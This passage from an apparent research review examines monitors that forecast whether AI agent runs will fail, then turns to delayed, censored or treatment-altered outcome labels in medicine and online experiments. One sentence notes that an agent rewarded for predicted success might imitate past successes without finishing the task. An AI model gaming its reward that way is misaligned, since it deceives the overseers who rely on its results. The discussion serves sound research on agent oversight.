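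Both assumptions can be weak in software development. METR's maintainers would have rejected nearly a third of the human fixes their projects had accepted, so their foresight is imperfect. The record of reverts at He and colleagues' company is incomplete, so hindsight is imperfect too. One possible compromise is to use later outcomes to train the overseer instead of the agent. A reviewer, or a model that assists one, could study which past changes caused trouble and then judge new changes before their results are known. The agent's own later results would not affect its reward. But if the past record contains only the faults somebody noticed, the reviewer will learn to overlook the rest.

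## Judging an agent's run before it ends

An overseer who approves each step of an agent's work, as in MONA, has to judge how useful a step will be before anyone knows its results. Developers face a similar problem when they want to correct or restart a running agent, or stop it from wasting money. They can ask whether the latest step was correct, or how likely the agent is to succeed from that point. Success usually means passing the task's tests or giving the right answer, regardless of what happens after the run.

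Whether a step is correct depends on the present, while the run's chance of success is a forecast, so the two judgments can differ. A mistyped command is a mistake, but it does almost no harm if the agent sees the error message and tries again. An agent can also correctly open a file and then misread its contents, which may cause the run to fail.

### From checking steps to forecasting success

Much of the early work used maths problems to train process reward models, which score every step of a solution and not just the final answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a language model had written to 12,000 problems. A positive label meant that the step was correct and reasonable. These labels, called PRM800K, describe the present state of the solution.

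Other labelling instructions combined the two questions. *AutoPRM* (2024) had annotators find the first "significant error", a step that contains wrong reasoning or that, unless revised, makes the correct solution unreachable. Every step before that error counted as correct and every step after it as incorrect.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with rollouts. A language model starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times, and the label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the label is 0.25. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this a soft label and contrasts it with a hard label, which is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds. Even when each rollout has only a 10% chance of success, the hard label from eight rollouts is 1 about 57% of the time.

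A rollout label is a forecast, but developers have used such labels to train models meant to check correctness. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that confusing forecasting with checking may limit how well these models perform. *SCAN* (2025) points out that the label also depends on the model doing the rollouts, which can make mistakes after a correct step. Labels also vary by chance. If the true probability of success is 50%, an estimate from eight rollouts will be off by at least 25 percentage points about 29% of the time. For this reason, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) recommends training on the numbers of successes and attempts instead of treating their ratio as exact.

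For agents, a forecast may be the only workable label. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so researchers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. For instance, it would be hard to say whether listing the files in a folder was "correct".

### The value of a prefix

The prefix value is the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from a given point with its remaining budget. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define it as:

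V(hₜ) = P(success | hₜ, this agent, B − t steps left)

Here hₜ is everything that happened in the first t steps, and B is the total number of steps allowed. The drop at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). In this invented run, a coding agent starts with a 60% chance of fixing a bug but fails.

| Step | What the agent does | Value afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report | 0.60 | 0 |
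| 2 | Finds the relevant folder | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 3 | Reads a file and blames the wrong class | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Edits that class | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Runs a test, which fails | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 6 | Submits the fix anyway | 0 | 0.10 |

A failed run ends with a value of zero, so the drops add up to 0.60, the chance of success at the start. Step 3 accounts for three-quarters of the loss. Someone reading the transcript might instead point to the edit at step 4 or the failed test at step 5, where the problem becomes visible, though running the test was sensible.

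*Rewarding Progress* (2024) had already proposed rewarding each step in a maths solution for how much it changes the chance of success. A step that only restates the question gets no reward, because a capable model is as likely to succeed before it as after it.

### Restarting agents from the middle of failed runs

Shen and colleagues measured prefix values for Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on problems from SWE-bench Verified. They replayed 47 failed runs, each in a fresh copy of its software environment, and checked that every command gave the same output as before. Then they let the agent continue from various points in each run, many times per point with new random seeds, for an average of 331 continuations per run.

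Four OpenAI models judged each run by reading it and marking the earliest mistake. Of their 188 answers, 162 marked a step and 26 reported no mistake. The agent's measured chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step, where the chance of success fell most.

Measurement error explains some of this mismatch. Shen and colleagues typically used 16 continuations on each side of a marked step, which is too few to detect a small drop reliably. In simulations based on the measured values, their full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore often disagree with the measurement, but measurement error alone doesn't explain agreement in only 7 of 188 cases, or less than 4%.

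The agent usually formed the wrong idea before it made a visible mistake. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class, and successful continuations fell from 9 out of 32 to none. The judges marked edits far more often, since that is where the agent writes a wrong idea into the code. In 30 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so a judge who has to name one mistake can't describe what happened.

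The mistakes that the judges marked may still have been real. The two newest models each marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, and an agent can make a real mistake, repair it and still succeed. Such a label could help a programmer review the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't show which step made a run fail. A human annotator marked a mistake in only one of the ten successful runs. Even so, the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten human-marked steps that the researchers measured.

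Prefix values can also show when to restart. Suppose a fresh attempt at the invented bug, using only the steps left, would succeed half the time. Restarting after step 2 would lower the chance of success from 65% to 50%, while restarting after step 3 would raise it from 20% to 50%. Shen and colleagues used their measurements to estimate the effect of restarting as soon as a fresh attempt's chance of success was at least ten percentage points higher. Expected success on the affected tasks rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a judge marked lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the judges would have interrupted successful runs.

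That comparison favours the measured values, because the researchers assumed that a system using them would never restart a run that was going to succeed. But they also ran 240 fresh attempts from the measured restart points, and the agent succeeded in 39% of them, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued without restarting.

A practical system couldn't use this method directly, since trying the task again takes far less computation than running 331 continuations. The evidence is also narrow, because only 21 of the 150 tasks had the two to six successes in eight attempts that the study required. The agent solved 77 tasks in all eight attempts and failed 28 in all eight. A prefix value applies only to one agent and one budget. When the researchers restored the full budget at each point in ten of the runs, the decisive step moved by more than three steps in four of them. With a weaker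 agent, the judges' labels were about as uninformative, but restarting at the measured point added only 0.05 because fresh attempts were less likely to succeed.

### Asking the agent how confident it is

Asking the agent is a way to estimate the chance of success with less compute. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that require long web searches. Five open models made eight attempts at each of 646 questions and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every action. The researchers also calculated four signals from the probabilities that the models assigned to the words they wrote.

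At the last step, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, none of the five signals exceeded 0.60, although using the lowest confidence so far gave an AUROC of 0.62. When Li and colleagues flagged runs with a confidence below 80 at the halfway point, 68% of the flagged runs failed. That is little better than flagging runs at random, since 62% of all runs failed.

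Their main explanation is path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70, and then for the Nobel laureate, with a confidence of 60. It abandoned both searches and combined the two clues. Its confidence was only 55 at that point, but the new search led to the right person, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95.

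On BrowseComp, the English-language web-search benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence was also more informative after the last switch. For one model on medium-difficulty questions, the AUROC rose from 0.54 just before the last switch to 0.82 five steps after it. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because those later steps are also closer to the end of the run. A live monitor also can't identify the last switch as it happens.

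The wording of the prompt is another possible cause. In the main experiment, the agent rated how likely its next action was to find relevant information. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts about the final answer, and confidence was still weak until late in the run. But both prompts were about the chance of success on the current path. A prefix value also includes the chance that the agent will change course and succeed another way.

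Early signals were better in some settings. On coding tasks in a command-line environment, where a bad change to a file persists, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through the run, depending on the model. Agents also switched paths less often on these tasks. On BrowseComp, a second model that watched for repeated failed searches had an AUROC of 0.68 halfway through, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence.

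### Hard tasks and failing runs

These AUROCs compare runs of different tasks, so part of the signal may come from recognising which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two problems from Django, a web programming project. An agent attempted each problem ten times, solving one of them nine times and the other once.

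Now take a predictor that never looks at a run. It gives every attempt at the easy problem a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard one a risk of 0.9. There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard problem and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are attempts at the same problem and have the same score, so each pair counts as half.
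- In one pair, the failure is on the easy problem and the success is on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them wrongly.

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.900. Within each problem, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.500. A developer can use the predictor to identify the harder problem, but not to decide which attempt at a problem to stop.

In general, if w is the share of pairs in which both runs have the same task and the same agent model, then:

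Pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC for all other pairs

In the Django example, w is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In one set of 5,000 runs on 500 tasks, w was about 0.0007, so improving the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004, too little for a developer to notice.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both figures on several large collections of repeated runs. The table shows results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models. The last row is based only on how often the same model failed its other attempts at the same task.

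| What the predictor sees | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate of other attempts, and nothing of this run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The later rows exclude short runs, but the within-task figure also rose when the researchers followed the same runs from turn 1 to turn 10. Within-task AUROC was mostly between 0.50 and 0.55 across the early monitors they tested, including some built by other teams. For a stronger coding model, it was still about 0.50 after 20 turns. Among 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict for the more capable ones, which suggests that monitoring may not get easier as agents improve.

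The study also found a flaw in how researchers often measure early prediction. A checkpoint at "25% of the run" depends on the run's final length, which isn't known while the run is in progress. Using such a checkpoint is another version of counting back from the outcome. One published method had an AUROC of 0.630 at that checkpoint, but 0.566 at a fixed turn with about as much of the run visible. Li and colleagues also measured progress as a share of the finished run, so their early figures may somewhat overstate performance.

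Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether a weak signal could still be useful if stopping bad runs saved enough money. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and simulated monitors of different quality that could stop a run after five turns. Stopping early increased the number of tasks solved only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Below those levels, the tokens saved didn't make up for the runs that would have succeeded if the monitor hadn't stopped them.

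Knowing which tasks were hard helped much more. With 2 million tokens, one model solved 162 tasks when the system favoured tasks with a high chance of success relative to the tokens they would use, compared with 53 when it took tasks in turn. A high pooled AUROC can therefore be useful for choosing tasks. The thresholds for stopping early apply to particular tasks and budgets. They are also based only on tokens and solved tasks, so a weaker monitor could be worth using if a failing agent might delete a customer's files.

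### Labels for failures that are still to come

Several recent monitors have better reported results, and they differ in how they label the training data. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a horizon label, which marks a prefix as positive if the run fails and has at most H steps left. With H = 3, a failed run of 20 steps has positive labels after steps 17 through 20 and negative labels before that. With no limit on the horizon, every prefix of a failed run is positive.

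Huang and colleagues trained a small neural network on these labels and set its alert threshold to allow false alarms in about 10% of successful runs. The table shows results on held-out runs, where the actual false-alarm rate was 7% to 12%. Lead is the average share of a failed run remaining at the first alert, counting failed runs the monitor missed as zero.

| Benchmark | Failures caught, H = 3 | Lead, H = 3 | Failures caught, no limit | Lead, no limit |
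|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

Removing the limit gives much earlier warnings, but the monitor then misses more failures on every benchmark except WebArena. PrefixGuard also ranked prefixes better than every earlier method in the comparison at every horizon tested.

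But every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, in other runs. The monitor may have learned which tasks usually end in failure and could then raise an alert early in any attempt at one. Huang and colleagues don't report a within-task AUROC, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the run itself. They acknowledge that nobody has measured performance on new tasks or new agents. With a short horizon, the monitor can also gain accuracy by recognising that a run is about to end.

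In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue against labelling every prefix of a failed run as failing, because the first few steps may have been good. They used a language model to read each failed run and find the first serious error that the agent never corrected. They labelled prefixes before the error as on track and those from the error onwards as failing. At a risk threshold of 0.5, monitors trained on these labels wrongly stopped about 28% of successful runs, while monitors trained on the final outcome stopped 87% to 93%.

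The choice of threshold may explain much of that gap. If 60% of runs fail, a well-calibrated forecast at the start of a run is a 60% risk of failure, so a threshold of 0.5 would stop every run immediately. The final outcome is the right label for training a forecast. Similar early prefixes will then have different labels, and the model learns the probability of failure from how often each label occurs. But the final outcome is a poor label for deciding whether the agent has already gone wrong, which is closer to what Pan, Shen and colleagues want to know.

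When they allowed each monitor to stop at most 20% of successful runs, their best monitors caught about 44% of failures on each of two benchmarks, slightly more than a method that needs access to the model's internal probabilities. They counted a failure as caught only if the monitor stopped the run at or after the labelled error. Both the training and the test therefore rely on a language model's judgement of the first lasting error. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, that kind of label rarely matched the decisive step. The researchers say their label doesn't prove the run was beyond recovery.

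### Learning from other attempts at the same task

The strongest evidence of a signal within tasks comes from comparing a run with earlier attempts at the same task. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, built a model called Precog-RM that does this in three steps:

1. It converts the actions and observations in each run into a list of numbers that represents the whole run.
2. It averages the lists for a few successful runs of the task, and separately for a few failed ones.
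3. It gives a new run a higher chance of success the closer its numbers are to the successful average.

On complete runs of tasks that were not in its training data, Precog-RM's AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the benchmark and the agent. The researchers calculated it separately for each task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain the result. But because the model had read the whole run, these scores measure how well it detects success or failure rather than how well it forecasts them.

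To forecast outcomes, Gill and colleagues trained a version on partial runs. It stops a run only when its predicted chance of success is above a high threshold or below a correspondingly low one, and otherwise abstains. At a threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of runs on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, predicted the outcome correctly in 84% of those, and saved 20% of all steps. On a benchmark of software function calls, it stopped 37% of runs, was correct in 90% of those, and saved 16% of all steps. On simulated medical consultations, its predictions were close to chance, but it stopped far fewer runs.

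These accuracies can't be compared directly with the 0.84 to 0.93 that early stopping required, because those are AUROCs for all runs. A model that abstains can be useful even if most runs give no early sign of how they will end. Predictions on τ²-Bench were somewhat overconfident, since those with at least 90% confidence were right only 84% of the time.

Precog-RM also had access to successful and failed attempts at the task it was judging, whereas the monitors in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' main tests judged unseen tasks. That limits it to work that agents do repeatedly, so it can't help with a user's one-off request.

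Another approach is to train a predictor on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, so that it can't use task difficulty to distinguish them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried this and got a within-task AUROC of only 0.547 after five turns. They also describe FailFast–RestartSmart, a system trained partly on such pairs, which reduced token use by 15% to 20% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its training also uses the agent's progress on tests during the run, and it raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. The two results are compatible if signs of failure appear mainly later in a run.

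Precog-RM suits reinforcement learning because an agent in training attempts the same tasks repeatedly. Gill and colleagues trained an agent on τ²-Bench in batches of 16 attempts at the same task. When Precog-RM predicted an attempt's outcome confidently, they stopped the attempt and used the prediction as the reward. One setting cut the computation needed for training by 47%. The agent trained this way solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training and 20.8% before training. With only three training runs per setting, the difference between 31.9% and 35.0% could be due to chance.

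A more cautious setting let at least four of the 16 attempts finish and receive their real reward. It saved only 10% of the computation, but the agent solved 35.6% of the test tasks. The real outcomes also provide a check on the predictor, because an agent rewarded for predicted success could learn to make its early steps resemble those of past successes without completing the task.

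## Training when outcomes are late, missing or changed by intervention

Developers can let an agent's run finish and see whether it succeeded, but researchers training a five-year medical forecast have to wait five years for each label. By then some patients have moved away, and others have had treatment that changed what happened to them. Researchers can still train a model, but the available methods all rest on assumptions that the data can't fully confirm.

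### People who leave early

Suppose a study follows ten people to estimate the two-year risk of a disease. Three fall ill within two years, three move away after one year while still healthy, and four are still healthy after two years. The three who moved are censored, meaning their two-year outcomes are unknown. Leaving them out gives an estimated risk of 3/7, or 43%, while counting them as healthy gives 3/10, or 30%.

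Either answer can be right, depending on when the three people fell ill. If they all fell ill in the first year, when all ten people were still in the study, the first-year risk is 30%. None of the four people who remained in the second year fell ill, so the two-year risk is also 30%. But if all three fell ill in the second year, when only seven people were still in the study, the two-year risk is 43%.

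Survival models cover both cases with one rule. They estimate the hazard, h, which is the chance that the event happens in a given period to someone who has reached that period without it:

Two-year risk = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂)

If the illnesses came first, h₁ is 3/10 and h₂ is 0. If the moves came first, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 3/7. If one person fell ill before the moves and two after, h₁ is 1/10, h₂ is 2/6 and the risk is 40%.

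Maystre and Russo (2022) show in *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis* how to train a survival model as an ordinary classifier. Each person gets one yes-or-no label for every period they were under observation. Someone who moved away after a year gets a "no" for the first year and no label for the second. In the retina study by Bora and colleagues, a survival model could have learned about later disease even from an eye that was healthy at 18 months and never examined again.

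This works only if people who leave have the same risk as similar people who stay. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) calls this assumption conditionally independent censoring, and uses a version of it for forecasts that a model updates as new measurements arrive. The assumption would fail if the three people had moved to be near a specialist after noticing symptoms. If all three then fell ill, the true risk would be 60%, but no one could tell from the study's data.

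### Predicting slow outcomes from early results

Survival models still need some people with long follow-up, and a new programme has none. Liang and colleagues avoided a similar wait by simulating what happened to their chatbot's customers. The surrogate index instead uses records of people whose long-term outcomes are already known. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, designed it to estimate the long-term effect of a treatment:

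1. Find an older dataset that contains both early results and the long-term outcome, and train a model to predict the outcome from the early results and people's background. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Run an experiment with the new treatment and record the early results.
3. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
4. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

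For example, a school district may want to know whether smaller classes will raise graduation rates. Suppose older records show that each extra point in maths is associated with a chance of graduating that is 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one that is 0.2 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 10, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 4 percentage points.

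The method needs three assumptions. First, the treatment and control groups must be alike apart from recorded differences, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early results must together satisfy Prentice's criterion, meaning that among people with the same early results and background, the treatment makes no further difference to the long-term outcome. Third, for people with the same early results and background, the long-term outcome must be distributed the same way in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Using several early results makes the second assumption more plausible. For example, clicks on an advert may predict sales, but a clickbait advert can raise clicks without raising sales, and measuring time spent on the seller's website as well would help to detect this.

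Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 5,445 welfare recipients to the programme or a control group and followed them for 36 quarters, or nine years. The programme raised average employment over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set the long-term results aside and tried to recover them with an index trained on 13,725 people in three other counties. The table compares the index with simply assuming that the average effect so far will last.

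| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so after six quarters the simple estimate was nearly twice the true effect. The index was close to the true effect by that point, more than seven years before the final result. But it was far too low after three quarters, and the researchers could tell that six were enough only because they had the nine-year data. They hope others will build a library of indices that have already matched long-term results, so that the next job-training study can start with one of them.

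They also used the full data to test the assumptions. Once six quarters of results were known, programme membership did not help to predict long-term employment, as Prentice's criterion requires. The comparability assumption failed, because employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than among people with similar records elsewhere. The estimate may still have been good because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's, but the gap would remain in a forecast for one person. Without assuming Prentice's criterion, the six-quarter data would have been compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

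### Evidence from online platforms

Internet companies face this problem constantly because most of their experiments last no more than a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts broadly agreed that it is often hard to improve on simply using the short-term effect on the metric of interest, the estimate that did badly in Riverside.

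The two groups judged success differently, which helps reconcile their findings. The experts mostly asked whether the short-term result would lead to the same decision as the long-term one. The simple estimate for Riverside would have passed that test, since it correctly showed that the programme helped. But it got the size of the effect wrong, which matters if a government is comparing the benefit with the cost.

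A short-term index can also agree with long-term results in most cases yet miss many of the changes worth launching. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared an index based on 14 days of Netflix data with the effects measured after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the index identified only 65% of the changes that the 63-day results would have supported launching. Overall agreement was probably so high because most changes had no clear effect on either measure.

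Sigerson and colleagues say that effects rarely change direction over time, but that changes to content quality are an exception. Facebook stopped using several quality signals, including one against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube made "trashy" videos less prominent, watch time was 0.5% lower than the comparison group's after three weeks but higher after three months.

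Hidden causes can also bias an index trained on ordinary usage records. For example, people with plenty of free time use a service heavily this week and are still using it next year, so a model may predict that anything that raises this week's use will keep people for longer. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such causes make the estimated long-term effects too high. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment for building or checking an index.

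A surrogate index can still be a better training label than the early result alone. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index for 18-month revenue to train a policy for choosing which customers to target. That policy detectably improved on the company's existing practice, while a policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not.

### Learning from one state to the next

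The surrogate index jumps from early results straight to the final outcome. Temporal-difference learning, a central method in reinforcement learning, takes many smaller steps. It trains a model so that its prediction at each moment agrees, on average, with its prediction at the next:

Value now = average of (reward received next + value of the next state)

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, illustrate the advantage with a company choosing between 100 web page designs. Suppose 1,000 people see each design, 5% click through to a checkout page, and 4% of those buy. Each design then leads to about 50 clicks and two sales. An estimate based on two sales is typically wrong by about 70%.

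Temporal-difference learning pools the data from all the designs, about 200 sales from 5,000 visits, to estimate how often people buy once they reach the checkout. It then multiplies that rate by each design's click rate. This reduces the typical error to about 15%. In a simulation with 2,000 sequences of 120 steps, the mean squared error of the estimated values was also about five times smaller than with direct estimation, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two starting states.

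The click is a surrogate here, so the method fails when the click is a poor surrogate. If a misleading design attracts people who never buy, the shared checkout rate will make that design look too good. The gain also depends on different sequences passing through the same states. An agent's prefix value follows the rule above, since the chance of success now is the average chance after the next step. But if the state is the full transcript, almost no two runs will share a state, and Cheikhi and Russo note that the gain can then disappear.

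Maystre and Russo apply the idea to survival models. In their version, the chance that a patient survives five more years equals the average chance of surviving four more years from the patient's condition next year. Training works as follows:

1. Divide each patient's history into pairs of consecutive visits, and start with a rough model.
2. For the first period after a visit, use what actually happened as the label.
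3. For every later period, use the model's own prediction from the next visit.
4. Retrain the model on these labels, then repeat until its predictions settle.

A patient who leaves after the second visit can therefore contribute to a five-year forecast. The usual alternative, landmarking, also trains on every visit but uses only the patient's recorded outcome, so this patient would contribute nothing beyond the second visit.

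The drawback is that most of the labels are predictions, so an error in one can spread to others. The method also assumes that each visit records everything relevant from earlier ones. If a doctor notes a heart attack at the first visit and the second visit's data omit it, the model will treat the patient as someone who never had one. Maystre and Russo describe a version with a setting that shifts weight from predictions to real outcomes.

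They tested the method on 312 patients with a rare liver disease and 467 with HIV; in each study, more than half the patients were censored. They scored it by the concordance index, which resembles AUROC but measures how often the model gives the higher risk to the person who has the event first. The method beat landmarking on both datasets. For the HIV patients, it did no better than a model that used only the first visit, probably because just one measurement changed between visits. On artificial data, it needed roughly a quarter as many sequences as landmarking to perform equally well, but the reduction for real patients is less clear.

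Maystre and Russo ignored the time between visits, which suits studies with regular appointments but not most hospitals. *Temporally consistent survival prediction for non-uniform longitudinal data* (Fah, Greiner and Dixon, 2026) develops a version for irregular visits. On three datasets with long histories, this version had about the same concordance as other methods but the best score on a measure that also reflects calibration. On three with short histories, it had the best concordance, but its other results were mixed. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) adapts the temporal-consistency approach to large datasets with long sequences.

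### Pretraining on later events

Hospitals with years of records can also use later events for pretraining, before they choose a particular outcome to forecast. Pretraining means training a network on a broad task first, so that it needs less data for a specific one. For medical scans, the broad task usually involves the image, the radiologist's report or the diagnoses from the same visit, all of which describe the patient at the time of the visit.

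In *Time-to-Event Pretraining for 3D Medical Imaging*, Huo, Fries and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 18,945 chest CT scans linked to patients' later records, with a median follow-up of five years. From each scan, the network learned to predict the time until the first appearance of each of 8,192 medical codes, such as a diagnosis of heart failure or a prescription for a blood thinner. They used a survival model to account for patients whose records ended before a code appeared.

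For comparison, they pretrained the same networks on snapshot labels, which used the same 8,192 codes but included only those recorded at the visit when the scan took place. They then froze each network and trained a small model on top of it to predict specific outcomes. The table gives the AUROC for death within 12 months.

| Network | No extra pretraining | Codes from the same visit | Time to later codes |
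|---|---|---|---|
| SwinUNETR | 0.685 | 0.670 | 0.788 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.575 | 0.692 | 0.725 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.554 | 0.643 | 0.792 |

Huo and colleagues report average gains of 23.7% in AUROC and 29.4% in concordance over networks with no extra pretraining, but some of those networks were barely better than guessing. The comparison with pretraining on snapshot labels is more informative. Across predictions of death, readmission and high blood pressure in the lungs, pretraining on later events raised AUROC by an average of 0.092 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.135) and concordance by 0.038.

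Some of that gain may come from having more labels. Following patients for years gave each scan about three times as many labels as a single visit did, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of training on later outcomes. The concordance scores were also between 0.71 and 0.74 for all eight outcomes, from fluid in the lungs to death, so the networks may mainly have learned how frail a patient is overall.

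Pretraining on later events did little harm to models' ability to detect present disease. In almost all such tests, Huo and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of pretraining, although ResNet-152's AUROC for acute clots in the lungs was 0.59 after pretraining on later events and 0.74 after pretraining on codes from the same visit.

The labels still depend on what doctors do, since a code appears when somebody makes a diagnosis or writes a prescription. The researchers also treated death as censoring. This approach estimates how often a condition would appear if nobody died first, which overstates how many patients will get it.

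### Combining many snapshots with a few later outcomes

A developer with half a million snapshots and a few thousand followed-up patients could pretrain a model on the snapshots and then adjust it to the patients' later outcomes. A direct test would compare this with training on the followed-up patients alone, using several different numbers of snapshots and followed-up patients, but the available evidence is less direct.

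Huo and colleagues pretrained networks on snapshot labels (same-visit codes), then trained a final model on later outcomes. Averaged over the seven AUROC tests, the networks scored about 0.04 higher with the snapshot labels than without them. The gain came from DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152, which had trained only on ordinary photographs. SwinUNETR, which had already trained on about 10,000 brain and chest scans, gained almost nothing. Snapshots may therefore help mostly by teaching a network to read scans. But both kinds of label came from the same scans, so the comparison doesn't show what a much larger set of snapshots would add.

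Wu and colleagues pretrained their eye-disease model on photographs labelled with the child's state both that day and at a later date. The full method's AUROC was 3.45% better than its competitors', but the method also predicted how the eye would change, which may account for the gain. The dementia model by Cai and colleagues estimates how often doctors confuse one type of dementia with another, so it can learn from their many diagnoses as well as the autopsies without treating the diagnoses as true. For a new patient, it uses only objective measurements, so it needs no doctor's diagnosis.

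Mixing the two labels is risky when they pick out different people, as in the earlier clinic example, where a raised marker identified the wrong group. The many snapshots could then outweigh the few later outcomes. A developer should choose the mixture that produces the model with the best predictions of outcomes in followed-up patients excluded from training.

### When treatment changes the label

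Even a complete set of later outcomes can mislead if doctors acted in the meantime. Suppose patients in group A have a 60% risk of a heart attack without treatment and a 15% risk with it. Doctors treat 80% of them, chosen regardless of risk. The share who have a heart attack is:

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 60% = 24%

Patients in group A receive a treatment and have a 24% risk, while patients in group B are untreated and have a 30% risk. A model trained on these outcomes correctly predicts both risks, so group B seems to be at higher risk. If a hospital used these scores to move the treatment from A to B, the risk in group A would rise to 60%.

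The prediction of 24% is right for a manager estimating how many beds group A will need under current practice. A doctor deciding whom to treat needs a prediction under a stated treatment, such as the patient's risk without the drug. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) defines such a target for patients whose treatment can change over time. The target specifies the moment of prediction, a sequence of treatments from then on, and a horizon. One example is the chance that a patient will be alive in ten days if given a drug for three days and then usual care. The effect of the drug is the difference between that chance and the chance under another sequence, given the same history.

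In group A, a researcher can estimate the untreated risk from the 20% whom doctors didn't treat, because the choice of whom to treat had nothing to do with risk. But doctors usually treat the patients they worry about most. Suppose half of group A has severe disease, with an untreated risk of 90%, and half has mild disease, with an untreated risk of 30%. If doctors treat every severe case and 60% of the mild ones, they still treat 80% of the group. All the untreated patients now have mild disease, and their 30% risk makes group A look exactly like group B.

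A model that also takes each case's severity as an input can avoid that mistake for mild cases. It can't learn the untreated risk of severe cases from these records, because doctors treated every severe case. Any estimate it gives of that risk depends on an assumption about how severe cases resemble mild ones.

### Unknown recoveries after cardiac arrest

The same gap has more serious consequences in intensive care. Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest are in a coma at first and may take days to wake. If doctors see no prospect of recovery, families usually agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can find out whether they would have recovered.

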